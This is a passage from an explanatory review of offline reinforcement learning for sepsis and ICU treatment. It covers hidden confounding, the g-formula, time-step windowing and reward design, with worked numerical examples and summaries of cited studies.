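If the records don't include severity, the simulator can learn only from the bottom row, where the death rate is 30.5% with the drug and 15.7% without it. The drug looks harmful because 73% of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 14% of the untreated ones.

An agent rewarded for survival would therefore learn never to give the drug. Under the doctors' own choices, 22.2% of patients died. The simulator would predict a death rate of 15.7% under the agent's policy, but the actual rate would be 26%. Giving everyone the drug would have lowered the rate to 19%.

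More records would only make these two percentages more precise. A forecast test like ALPACA's wouldn't reveal the problem, because if the same doctors saw 1,000 new patients, about 30.5% of those they treated would again die, as predicted.

If the records do include severity, the simulator can learn the death rate in each severity group, with and without the drug, and weight it by the group's share of patients. The overall death rate is then 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19% with the drug and 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% without it.

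### Three conditions for reading causes from records

This correction depends on three conditions, which Li, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *G-Net*, state for treatments that continue over time.

*Consistency* means that a patient's recorded outcome on a treatment is the one they would have had if a policy had assigned that treatment. This assumption is doubtful when one label covers several versions of a treatment, such as different doses. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) add in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* that one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. This can fail for hospital infections, because curing one patient may protect others.

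*No unmeasured confounding* means that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the later outcome. This must hold at every decision, so it isn't enough to record how ill patients were on arrival. Tjandra and colleagues stress that researchers can't verify this condition from observational data. Researchers have to ask the clinicians who made the decisions what they took into account.

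*Positivity* means that, among patients with the same history, doctors in the data sometimes made the choice that the new policy would make. Researchers can partly check this by training a model to predict who gets the treatment. If it predicts almost perfectly, similar patients rarely received different treatments, so a simulator has to extrapolate. *ICare-DT* (2026) tested 16 standard methods for estimating treatment effects and found that, outside the range of treatments in the data, none did better than predicting no effect.

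### From one decision to a sequence

The *g-formula* extends the severity calculation to a series of decisions. Let $l_t$ be the patient's measurements at time $t$, and let $a_t$ be the treatment that policy $g$ picks from the history so far. The probability of outcome $y$ under the policy is

$$P(Y_g = y) = \sum_{l_0,\ldots,l_K} p(y \mid l_{0:K}, a_{0:K}) \prod_{t=0}^{K} p(l_t \mid l_{0:t-1}, a_{0:t-1})$$

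The product is the probability of one possible course of measurements when the policy chooses the treatments. The other term is the probability of the outcome after that course. The formula multiplies the two and adds up the results for every possible course.

There are usually too many courses to add up, so a computer samples them by simulating many patients under the policy and averaging their outcomes. A learned simulator already does this, so its simulated histories, or *rollouts*, estimate the policy's effect if the three conditions hold and the model has learned the probabilities correctly. If the records omit severity, the same procedure gives the misleading 15.7%.

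### When a measurement is both a result and a reason

Confounding is harder to handle when past treatment affects a measurement that doctors use to choose the next treatment. Suppose doctors decide by coin toss who gets a drug on Monday. By Tuesday, 30% of the treated patients and 60% of the untreated ones have low blood pressure. The doctors then give the drug to 80% of patients with low pressure and 20% of those with normal pressure.

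Among patients with low blood pressure on Tuesday, 40% die if they get the drug that day and 50% die if they don't. Among those with normal blood pressure, 5% die with the drug and 10% die without it. Monday's dose affects survival only by changing Tuesday's blood pressure.

In the records, 27.1% of patients who got the drug on both days died, compared with 20.9% of those who never got it. The drug again looks harmful because doctors prescribe it in response to low pressure.

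Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure removes this bias but creates another. The drug now appears to prevent 10 deaths per 100 patients with low pressure and 5 per 100 with normal pressure. These figures include the benefit of Tuesday's dose but none of the benefit of Monday's, which came from preventing low pressure.

The g-formula avoids both mistakes by accounting for how the policy changes blood pressure. If everyone gets the drug on both days, 30% have low pressure, and the death rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%. If nobody gets it, 60% have low pressure, and the death rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. The drug therefore prevents 18.5 deaths per 100 patients, far more than either comparison showed.

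*A target trial emulation of dexmedetomidine to treat agitation* used the g-formula because doctors in intensive care adjust dexmedetomidine, a sedative, as the patient's condition changes. The study estimated how patients' conditions changed every six hours, then compared always giving the drug with never giving it.

### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

Sometimes the missing information is the purpose of care. When a patient is dying, the doctors and family may agree to stop aggressive treatment and keep the patient comfortable. The records then show a very sick patient, a falling drug dose and a death. If the state doesn't include that decision, an agent trained to imitate doctors may learn to withdraw treatment from the sickest patients, including some who could recover.

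A simulator trained on the same records could make the opposite mistake and overestimate the treatment's benefit, because many deaths would occur after treatment ended.

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested for this kind of imitation in agents trained on MIMIC-III. They altered patients' measurements and checked whether the recommended doses changed as sepsis guidelines advise. One agent lowered the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure as lactate rose, which contradicts the guidelines because rising lactate is a warning sign in sepsis. Another agent, with several safeguards against copying biased decisions, responded sensibly.

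A standard accuracy score can miss this failure because an agent scores well by matching the recorded doses, including those given to dying patients. The audit is a better safety check, but passing it shows only that an agent follows the guidelines in the tested cases, not that its advice would improve survival.

### Neural networks for the g-formula

Li and colleagues designed G-Net, which uses recurrent neural networks to estimate the probabilities in the g-formula. They tested it on CVSim, a set of equations for the heart and circulation that gives the outcome under any treatment.

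G-Net was trained on simulated patients who received fluids or blood-pressure drugs under one rule. It then predicted what would happen to new patients who switched to a different rule, or to no treatment, about halfway through. Networks that used the whole history predicted more accurately than linear models that used only the current measurements. But all the versions were overconfident, since the ranges that should have contained the true value half the time did so less often.

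The simulated doctors based their decisions only on measurements that G-Net also received, so there was no hidden confounding. The experiment shows that the method can work when the three conditions hold, but not whether they hold in hospital records.

A simulator can also underestimate a treatment's effect when the data include every relevant variable. Tjandra and colleagues explain that a model with treatment as one of many inputs may shrink the effect towards zero, because standard training methods favour simpler models. They suggest checking for the opposite problem, overestimated effects, by adding an invented treatment that does nothing. If the model predicts a benefit from it, some of the model's other estimated benefits may also be false.

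### Designing the trial that nobody ran

In *target-trial emulation*, researchers first describe the randomised trial that would answer the question, specifying who could join, which treatments they would compare, when follow-up would begin and what they would measure. They then follow this plan as closely as existing records allow. *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* gives the example of when to make a change in the care of intubated patients. A trial wouldn't include patients who clearly needed the change or clearly couldn't have it, so the emulation should exclude them too.

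*Early versus deferred intravenous calcium in patients with sepsis and ionized hypocalcemia* shows how researchers choose a fair starting point. A patient entered the study when a blood test showed moderately low calcium. The researchers made two copies of each patient's record and assigned one to each strategy. Early treatment meant starting calcium within two hours, and deferred treatment meant giving none for at least six. When the patient's actual care departed from a strategy, the researchers stopped following that copy.

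The copies matter for patients who die quickly. Someone who dies after one hour without calcium was still following both strategies, so the death counts against both. If it counted only against deferral, early treatment would look better simply because patients must survive long enough to receive it.

This design can still produce bias if the patients who depart from a strategy are sicker than the others. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but emulation doesn't remove hidden confounding.

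### How closely do these estimates match real trials?

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulated results with those of the corresponding trials. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely followed the trial's design. On average, the emulations neither overestimated nor underestimated the benefit of treatment, but about four in ten estimates differed from the trial's by at least 20%.

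These results support careful use of records to compare two treatments, but they are less informative about the policies RL agents learn. Only two of the 106 pairs concerned intensive care, and only about ten used methods such as the g-formula. All the emulations also came after the trials had reported, so the researchers could already have known the trials' results.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of studies that used routine health data and were published before the trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effects. They also covered a wider range of designs, so knowing the trial results may not be the only reason for the difference.

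*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) applied the same idea to a learned simulator called HealthFormer. The researchers generated patients who resembled the participants in published trials, added a treatment to their records, and compared the predicted effect with the trial's result. They also checked secondary effects, such as whether the weight-loss drug semaglutide changed blood pressure.

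A simulator could match a trial's average exactly and still make serious errors. Suppose it overestimates a drug's benefit by five percentage points in half of patients and underestimates it by five in the rest. The average would be right, but an agent could still treat the wrong people. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes methods that search for groups of patients in which the observational and randomised estimates disagree.

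### How much hidden confounding would change the advice?

When researchers can't rule out hidden confounding, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe its strength with a number, $\Gamma$ (gamma). Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the recorded probability of treatment $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi(a \mid s,u)$ be the probability if we also knew the hidden factor $u$. They assume that

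$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi(a \mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi(a \mid s,u))}{\pi(a \mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi(a \mid s))} \le \Gamma$$

$\Gamma = 1$ means there is no hidden confounding, and $\Gamma = 2$ means the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds of treatment.

In the severity example, 440 of the 1,000 patients got the drug. To estimate what would happen if everyone got it, each treated patient has to represent 1,000/440 = 2.27 patients. With $\Gamma = 2$, this number can range from 1.64 to 3.55. The most favourable estimate for the drug assumes that each of the 134 treated patients who died represents only 1.64 people, which gives 219 deaths, or 21.9%. Repeating this calculation gives the following ranges:

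| $\Gamma$ | Deaths if everyone gets the drug | Deaths if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 15.7% |
| 1.5 | 24.8–39.0% | 13.4–19.2% |
| 2 | 21.9–47.5% | 12.3–22.6% |
| 5.1 | 16.8–61.8% | 10.2–44.0% |
| Truth | 19% | 26% |

When $\Gamma$ is 1.5, withholding the drug still looks better whatever the hidden factor is. The ranges begin to overlap at about 1.9, so a researcher who thought that doctors' unrecorded judgements could double the odds of treatment should not trust that conclusion. The true value is 5.1, because the odds of treatment were 4 to 1 for severe patients and about 0.79 to 1 overall. At that value, the ranges contain the right answers but are too wide to show which policy is better. Researchers can't determine $\Gamma$ from the data, so they have to judge which values are plausible.

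Kallus and Zhou extended this method to sequences of decisions that continue indefinitely. They calculate ranges that are as narrow as the data and assumptions allow, but they assume that past treatment doesn't influence the hidden factor. This may be reasonable for a patient's income or attitude to risk, but it would often be wrong for hidden severity, which treatment is supposed to change.

Even weak confounding can cause large errors when it recurs over a sequence of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a drug that has no effect. Suppose half of patients will recover with or without the drug, and the other half will not. At each decision, doctors give the drug to 59% of the patients who will recover and 41% of the others. After ten decisions, 97% of the patients who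 got the drug every time recover, compared with 3% of those who never got it.

Namkoong and colleagues obtained useful ranges by assuming that hidden confounding affects only one decision. In simulated sepsis, they compared two policies that differed only in whether patients received antibiotics at the start. The ranges for the two policies did not overlap until $\Gamma$ reached 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler method. (They define $\Gamma$ differently, by directly comparing patients with different hidden factors, so the severity example would have a value of 16.) Their assumption fits when a doctor makes an unrecorded judgement on admission and the team then follows a protocol, but not when doctors reassess the patient at the bedside every few hours.

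*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) found that when confounding can affect every decision, the uncertainty grows with the number of decisions. Its bounds are provably as tight as possible, so a better algorithm could not narrow them.

### Using chance differences between doctors

An *instrumental variable* can sometimes reveal a treatment's effect even when severity is hidden. It must change the chance of treatment, affect the outcome only through the treatment, and be unrelated to severity.

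Suppose two doctors work alternate shifts, so each sees the same mix of patients. Doctor A treats 90% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones, while Doctor B treats 70% and 10%. Their combined treatment rates match those in the severity example. Overall, A treats 54% of patients and B treats 34%. With the same death rates as in that example, 21.5% of A's patients die and 22.9% of B's.

Treating an extra 20% of patients therefore lowers the death rate by 1.4 percentage points. Dividing 1.4 by 0.2 gives a benefit of seven points per patient treated, which equals the true average difference between 26% and 19%, even though the calculation doesn't use severity.

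The method requires the doctors to differ only in how often they prescribe this drug. If A were also better at choosing antibiotics, the drug's estimated benefit would include the patients saved by better antibiotics. The result also applies only to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. If all of A's extra prescriptions went to severe patients, the estimated benefit would be 10 points.

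The approach also needs a lot of data, because a difference of 1.4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance without about 7,000 patients per doctor. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses instruments to evaluate RL policies. A suitable instrument is harder to find for a long sequence of treatments, because it has to keep influencing the treatment choices without affecting the patient in any other way.

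### What would have happened to this patient?

Even a simulator with the right effects can't determine what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. In the severity example, 50% of severe patients die without the drug and 40% die with it. Those rates don't determine whether the drug would have saved a given severe patient who died without it.

Suppose 50 of every 100 patients die without a drug and 40 of every 100 die with it, and we want to know the chance that a patient who died untreated would have survived with the drug. If the drug never harms anyone, 40 of every 50 patients who died untreated would have died with it too and 10 would have survived, so the chance is 20%. But the drug might instead save all 50 and kill 40 of the 50 patients who would have lived without it, in which case this patient would certainly have survived. Even a perfect randomised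 trial couldn't distinguish the two possibilities, because the death rates would be the same.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes an assumption for cases with more than two outcomes. A patient who had outcome $i$ could have had outcome $j$ under another treatment only if that treatment raises the probability of $j$ relative to that of $i$. With two outcomes, the assumption means that a treatment that helps on average never harms anyone, which gives the 20% answer.

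They apply the assumption with a *Gumbel-max model*, which generates the patient's next state, $S'$, as follows:

$$S' = \arg\max_j \left\{\log p(j \mid s,a) + g_j\right\}$$

Each $g_j$ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. The state with the highest total becomes the next state. To estimate what would have happened under another treatment, the researchers find random numbers that could have produced the patient's actual history, then change the treatment but keep those numbers, which represent the patient's luck. The model can reproduce any set of probabilities, so no data could show that it is wrong about individual patients.

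Oberst and Sontag used counterfactual histories, which simulate how the same patients would have fared under a different policy, to find errors in an agent's policy for treating simulated sepsis. The simulated doctors could see patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, but the researchers left both out of the simulator used to train the agent. Standard evaluation methods rated the agent's policy above the doctors', although it was much worse. Averaging over the counterfactual histories overestimated the policy just as much, because it relied on the same faulty simulator.

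The individual histories were more useful. In about 10% of cases, the simulator predicted that a patient who had died would have survived under the agent's policy. The full record of one such patient showed that the agent would have mistakenly stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. In the training data, patients whose other vital signs were normal usually went home when doctors stopped treatment. The doctors had checked their glucose first, but the simulator had learned that stopping treatment was enough for these patients to go home.

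## How do the choice of patient state, time step and reward change the advice?

Before training an agent, researchers decide what patient information to include in its state, how often it will act and what will earn it a reward. The error at the end of the last section occurred because the researchers had deliberately left glucose out of the state. But choices that look reasonable can also change an agent's advice a great deal.

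In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) measured how much these choices change the advice. They trained agents on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, changing one choice at a time. Each agent selected one of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and one of five for vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Nobody knows how these patients would have fared on other treatments, so the researchers couldn't tell which agent was best. They instead compared how often each agent recommended each combination of doses.

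### What the state leaves out

The Markov property requires the state to include everything in a patient's past that affects what happens next. If the state contains only today's measurements, the model assumes that yesterday's drugs can affect the patient only through those measurements. Lu and colleagues consider this implausible. Fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can have serious long-term effects on the heart and circulation that don't appear in short-term measurements.

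When they left past treatment out of the state, the agent recommended a vasopressor at every time point. Its average doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids. An invented example with 200 patients who all have low blood pressure shows how this can happen:

| Fluid so far | Given another litre | Deaths | Not given it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little (100) | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
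| A lot (100) | 20 | 9 (45%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All (200) | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 38 (38%) |

Another litre helps patients who have had little fluid and harms those who have had a lot, and the doctors mostly give or withhold it accordingly. An agent whose patient state leaves out earlier fluid can learn only from the bottom row, where the litre seems to prevent 13 deaths per 100 patients. It would give everyone the litre and predict that 25% would die, but 32.5% would die, compared with 31.5% under the doctors. An agent whose patient state included earlier fluid would give the litre only to patients who had had little, and 30% of all patients would die.

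The agent also repeats the error if the patient's pressure is still low after the extra litre, because it receives the same state as before and recommends another litre. According to Lu and colleagues, all three earlier sepsis studies that used this type of algorithm had left out treatment history.

Including a variable in the state doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it well. The state in this study included the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a worst possible total of 24. But the agents were five to seven times more likely than doctors to give vasopressors to patients who scored below 5. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses, but the agents rarely did. Lu and colleagues suspect that the agents were not adjusting properly for severity, which was the source of confounding in the previous section's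 example.

The difficulty arises partly because a neural network usually compresses the patient's history into a short list of numbers before the agent sees it. The researchers tried two common types of network, LSTM and GRU, which perform about equally well on many other tasks. The agent gave fluids much more often with the GRU than with the LSTM. When the agent's state also lacked treatment history, the agent using the GRU gave the maximum dose of both treatments most of the time. No clinical knowledge favours one network over the other. Both learn to reproduce the patient's measurements, but a network can do this well and still discard a detail that predicts who will benefit from a drug.

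Changing only the random seed also changed how often the agent used vasopressors, yet the resulting policies had similar estimated values. The records therefore couldn't show which policy was better, much as test scores couldn't distinguish the two activity equations in Saboo and colleagues' Alzheimer's model.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges that the strict Markov assumption is unlikely to hold in intensive care. Its patient state may not fully capture decisions about antibiotics, earlier treatment or the doctor's judgement. The paper therefore presents its steroid policy as a source of hypotheses.

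### When a missing test is a clue

A doctor's decision to order a test can reveal a lot about a patient. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients are getting worse. Doctors order a lactate test for 80% of these patients and for 20% of the others, so they test 38 people, of whom 24 are getting worse. Even before the result comes back, the chance that a tested patient is getting worse is 63%, up from 30% for all patients. For an untested patient, the chance falls to 10%.

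Many researchers fill each gap with the patient's last recorded value, which hides when the patient was tested and makes old values look new. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, point out that a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is not a reliable sign that a patient is stable now. A better state includes the time since each measurement, as medDreamer's does, but the agent then depends on how doctors order tests. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of deteriorating. In a hospital that tests everyone every four hours, a lactate order would not change that estimate, but an agent trained at a hospital where such an order signals higher risk would overreact to it.

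Missing outcomes are harder to deal with, because they can bias the reward itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) studies outcomes whose values affect whether they are recorded, as when patients with worsening symptoms skip a questionnaire about how they feel. Suppose half of the patients on a drug feel well. If 90% of them return the form and only 30% of the others do, 75% of the returned forms will be favourable, and the drug will look much better than it is.

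Wei and colleagues correct for missing outcomes by using what happens next. Among patients who returned the form, suppose the next blood test is normal for 80% of those who felt well and 20% of those who felt unwell. If half of *all* patients have a normal test, then half of all patients must have felt well, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Wei and colleagues extend this reasoning to sequences of decisions. They also record in the state whether the last outcome was missing, so that a policy can be more cautious when it was.

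This correction works only if, among patients who felt the same, returning the form is unrelated to the blood test. If people who skip the form also skip their medicine, the correction will be wrong, and we may not be able to tell from the records.

### Which came first, the reading or the drug?

Most RL algorithms are designed for decisions at regular intervals, so researchers divide patient records into windows of equal length. In sepsis research the window is usually four hours. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trace this convention to the AI Clinician, an influential 2018 sepsis model. Ten of the 13 earlier studies they list used only four-hour windows.

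Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 80 at 07:00 and 55 at 08:30. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 09:00, and by 11:00 the pressure has risen to 75. After averaging the readings in each window, researchers can line up the readings and the drug in two ways:

| Timeline | State | Action | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 55, at 08:30 | Drug, at 09:00 | 75, at 11:00 |
| State from the same window | 65, from 08:00 to 12:00 | Drug, from 08:00 to 12:00 | Readings after 12:00 |
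| State from the window before | 80, from 04:00 to 08:00 | Drug, from 08:00 to 12:00 | 65, from 08:00 to 12:00 |

If the state and the drug come from the same time window, a reading taken at 11:00 can count as a reason for a decision the doctor made at 9:00. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo found in *Off by a Beat* (2026) that most RL studies of sepsis make this mistake. In *Position* (2024), Luo, Pan and colleagues rebuilt a standard sepsis dataset and removed a more direct leak. The state had included the amount of fluid given in the current four hours, which is part of the action the agent is supposed to choose.

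Including readings taken after a treatment decision in the patient state can hide a drug's benefit completely. In the previous section's two-day example, comparing patients with the same blood pressure on Tuesday concealed the benefit of Monday's dose. An agent whose state for Monday included Tuesday's pressure would make the same mistake. At the bedside, it would also have to make Monday's decision without a reading it had relied on in training.

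Sun and Tang correct the timeline by using the measurements from one window to choose the treatment in the next. This stops the agent from using future measurements, but it can create a different error. In the example, the fall to 55 happened in the same window as the drug, so a drug that raised the patient's pressure by 20 appears to have lowered it by 15.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, by Frost, Vaidya and Harris, shows how common this reversal is. They examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin and found 39,342 cases in which a high glucose reading led staff to increase insulin, typically within 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading led them to reduce or stop it. Dividing the records into windows reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs, and longer windows reversed more of them. This happens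 because staff respond so quickly that the reading and the response often fall in the same window. If windows start at arbitrary times, events 14 minutes apart will share a one-hour window about 77% of the time and a four-hour window about 94%.

Averaging the readings in a window also hides emergencies. A glucose reading of 50 mg/dl is dangerously low, but if the next reading is 130, the average of the two is a healthy 90.

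One way to avoid both kinds of error is to end the window when treatment starts and move any later readings into the next window. Lu and colleagues did this in 2020 and noted that it was rare in RL research. In the example, the state would then include the reading of 55, and the reading of 75 would fall in the next window, after the drug.

### A policy that looked good only on paper

Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator to test whether these distortions harm patients. They changed the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied randomly from ten minutes to two hours. An RL agent trained to be competent but imperfect acted as the clinician and produced ten million steps of records. The researchers then trained new agents on four versions of these records. One kept the original timing, one treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, one averaged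 the data over two-hour windows, and one averaged it over four-hour windows.

They tested the new agents on virtual patients not used for training. With the original timing, both RL algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, every agent did worse than the clinician, and some scored 60% lower than agents trained on the original records.

Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's value from past data, would have missed this problem. It predicted that agents trained on the averaged records would score 1.5 to 3 times as high as the clinician, but in the simulator they matched the clinician or did worse. The estimates were reasonably accurate for agents trained on the original timing. They failed for the averaged records because the evaluation was fitted to the same distorted histories as the agents and reproduced their errors.

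Shorter steps didn't solve the problem either. Dividing the records into ten-minute steps gave fairly accurate estimates but weaker policies than keeping the original timing. An agent trained on these steps chooses each dose as if it could be adjusted ten minutes later, so it can cause harm if the dose then runs for two hours. But these agents also did worse than expected when they could adjust the dose every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated because each two-hour decision had become twelve.

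They recommend keeping the real intervals and using a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. The agent then estimates the value of a decision as

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward collected before the next decision, $\Delta t$ is the time until that decision and $V(s')$ is the value of the state the patient is in by then. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten minutes, future rewards count for 94% after a one-hour gap and 89% after a two-hour gap. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* had already described how to adapt almost any offline method that estimates values in this way. But of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

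The simulated trial is strong evidence that windows can ruin a policy and hide the damage, because the researchers could check the predictions against what happened. But it can't show how large the effect would be for sepsis. The simulated patients had few measurements, which may have made the agents more sensitive to lost information. The gaps between decisions were also random, whereas real doctors return sooner to patients who worry them.

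### Does a shorter step give better advice?

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They converted each policy's doses so they could also evaluate it on records with a different step length. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's score is an estimate of the percentage of patients who would survive under it. Under the doctors' actual treatment, 94.1% survived.

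| Policy's step | Scored on 1-hour records | 2-hour records | 4-hour records | 8-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

The researchers conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. The table supports this only weakly. A four-hour policy scored highest, but that estimate carries about as much information as 26 patients would, and most of the uncertainty ranges overlap. The table also covers only one of the two versions of the algorithm they tried. With the other version, the eight-hour policy scored highest on one-hour records, although that estimate was even less reliable.

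The comparison also changed how heavily each agent discounted the future, because Sun and Tang trained every agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, whatever the step length. Survival 72 hours from now was therefore worth 49 points to the one-hour agent, 83 to the four-hour agent and 91 to the eight-hour agent. The four-hour agent would need a factor of about 0.96 to discount at the same hourly rate as the one-hour agent.

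In the study by Lu and colleagues, lengthening the time step from one hour to four made the agent recommend vasopressors 40% more often. With the GRU network, the longer time step mainly increased the use of fluids. The effect of the time step therefore depends on how the patient's state is represented, so testing one choice at a time can miss the interaction between them.

### Rewarding survival, or signs of it

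Survival is usually the outcome that patients and doctors care about most, but it is hard to learn from as a reward. An agent may make 18 decisions over three days and receive one reward at the end, which doesn't show which decisions mattered. When Lu and colleagues replaced a short-term reward with rewards based on survival time and the final SOFA score, the agents gave high doses of fluid more often, and their policies varied more from one random seed to the next.

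Researchers also have to decide how long a patient must live to count as a survivor. Luo and colleagues used death in hospital instead of death within 90 days to strengthen the link between treatment and outcome. The *medR* study counted only deaths before discharge from intensive care, on the grounds that an agent can't control what happens later. That makes learning easier, but a patient who dies a week after leaving intensive care counts as a success, even if the treatment there contributed to the death.

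An organ-failure score such as SOFA gives the agent feedback at every step, which is why *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses it. However, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular part of the score depends on the vasopressor dose. In the original scoring system, a patient on a high dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, gets 4 points, while a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets only 1. An agent could therefore improve the score by three points immediately by stopping the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure collapsed. Other organs might fail later and reverse the gain, but an agent with a low discount factor would give little weight to those later failures.

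Many researchers combine several signals in the reward, and the weights can have surprising effects. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) adds 15 points for survival, subtracts 15 for death, and subtracts 0.125 for each additional SOFA point. It also adds $-2\tanh(\Delta)$ for a change in lactate of $\Delta$, so no single lactate change can count for more than 2 points. A lactate rise of one unit therefore lowers the reward by 1.52 points, as much as a SOFA increase of about 12, which is half the scale.

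The cap also creates a loophole that rewards a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery. If a patient's lactate jumps by four units in one step, the agent loses 2.0 points. If it then falls by one unit in each of the next four steps, the agent gains 6.1. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the agent has earned about 4 points. This rule and ALPACA's zero reward for ending a simulation early both look neutral, but an agent could gain from either.

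Xu and colleagues describe a well-known way to prevent this, called potential-based shaping. They give each state a health score, $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step. Without discounting, a patient who gets worse and then recovers to the same score earns zero from this term, however fast each change happens. The term can speed up learning and provably doesn't change which policy is best, so it also can't correct a main reward that leaves out something important.

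Small rewards can also add up to outweigh large ones. *ABC'S of AI* raises this concern about OVISS, an RL study of when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. Its reward included −20 for death and +1 whenever the norepinephrine dose fell, with a discount factor of 0.99. If only these two terms are counted, the discounted total would be +1.8 for a patient whose dose fell at 20 steps in a row and who then died. Few real patients would follow that course, but it shows that a penalty of 20 for death doesn't ensure that survival takes priority.

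### How bad is a side effect?

Suppose a high dose of a vasopressor gives a patient an 80% chance of survival and a 30% chance of permanent harm. A low dose gives a 77% chance of survival and a 10% chance of the same harm. If survival is worth 100 points and the harm costs $w$ points, the two doses are worth

$$\text{high} = 80 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{low} = 77 - 0.1w$$

The two doses have equal expected reward when the penalty for harm, $w$, is 15. An agent will choose the high dose if $w$ is lower and the low dose if it is higher. Rewarding survival alone sets $w$ to zero, which is also a judgement, that side effects don't matter, and few patients would agree with it.

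The weight $w$ depends on what the patient values, so better data can't determine it, though they could make the four percentages more accurate. Two patients with identical measurements could reasonably want different doses. In practice, researchers usually choose one weight for everyone. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) adds a penalty for vasopressor use to a reward based on SOFA, and Xu and colleagues penalize more intensive treatment. A hospital could instead train policies with several weights and, if there were time, let the patient or family choose between them.

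### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid setting the reward weights by hand. They used a large language model to read the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays and rate each patient's course from 1 to 5. They then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each state and action, so that courses with higher ratings would receive a higher total reward. When three clinicians rated 150 of the summaries, the language model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another.

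The researchers compared this reward with three common ones by measuring how closely each patient's total reward tracked other outcomes. NEWS2 is a warning score based mainly on vital signs. Both score-based rewards also included a term for survival.

| Reward | Death | Days without organ support | Vasopressor use | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
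| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Learned from notes | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.30 | 0.59 |

The learned reward tracked death slightly less closely than the survival reward did, but it tracked every measure of recovery more closely. Some of this was expected, because the summaries describe the patient's condition at discharge and where they went next. Still, the notes clearly contain information about recovery that survival records lack.

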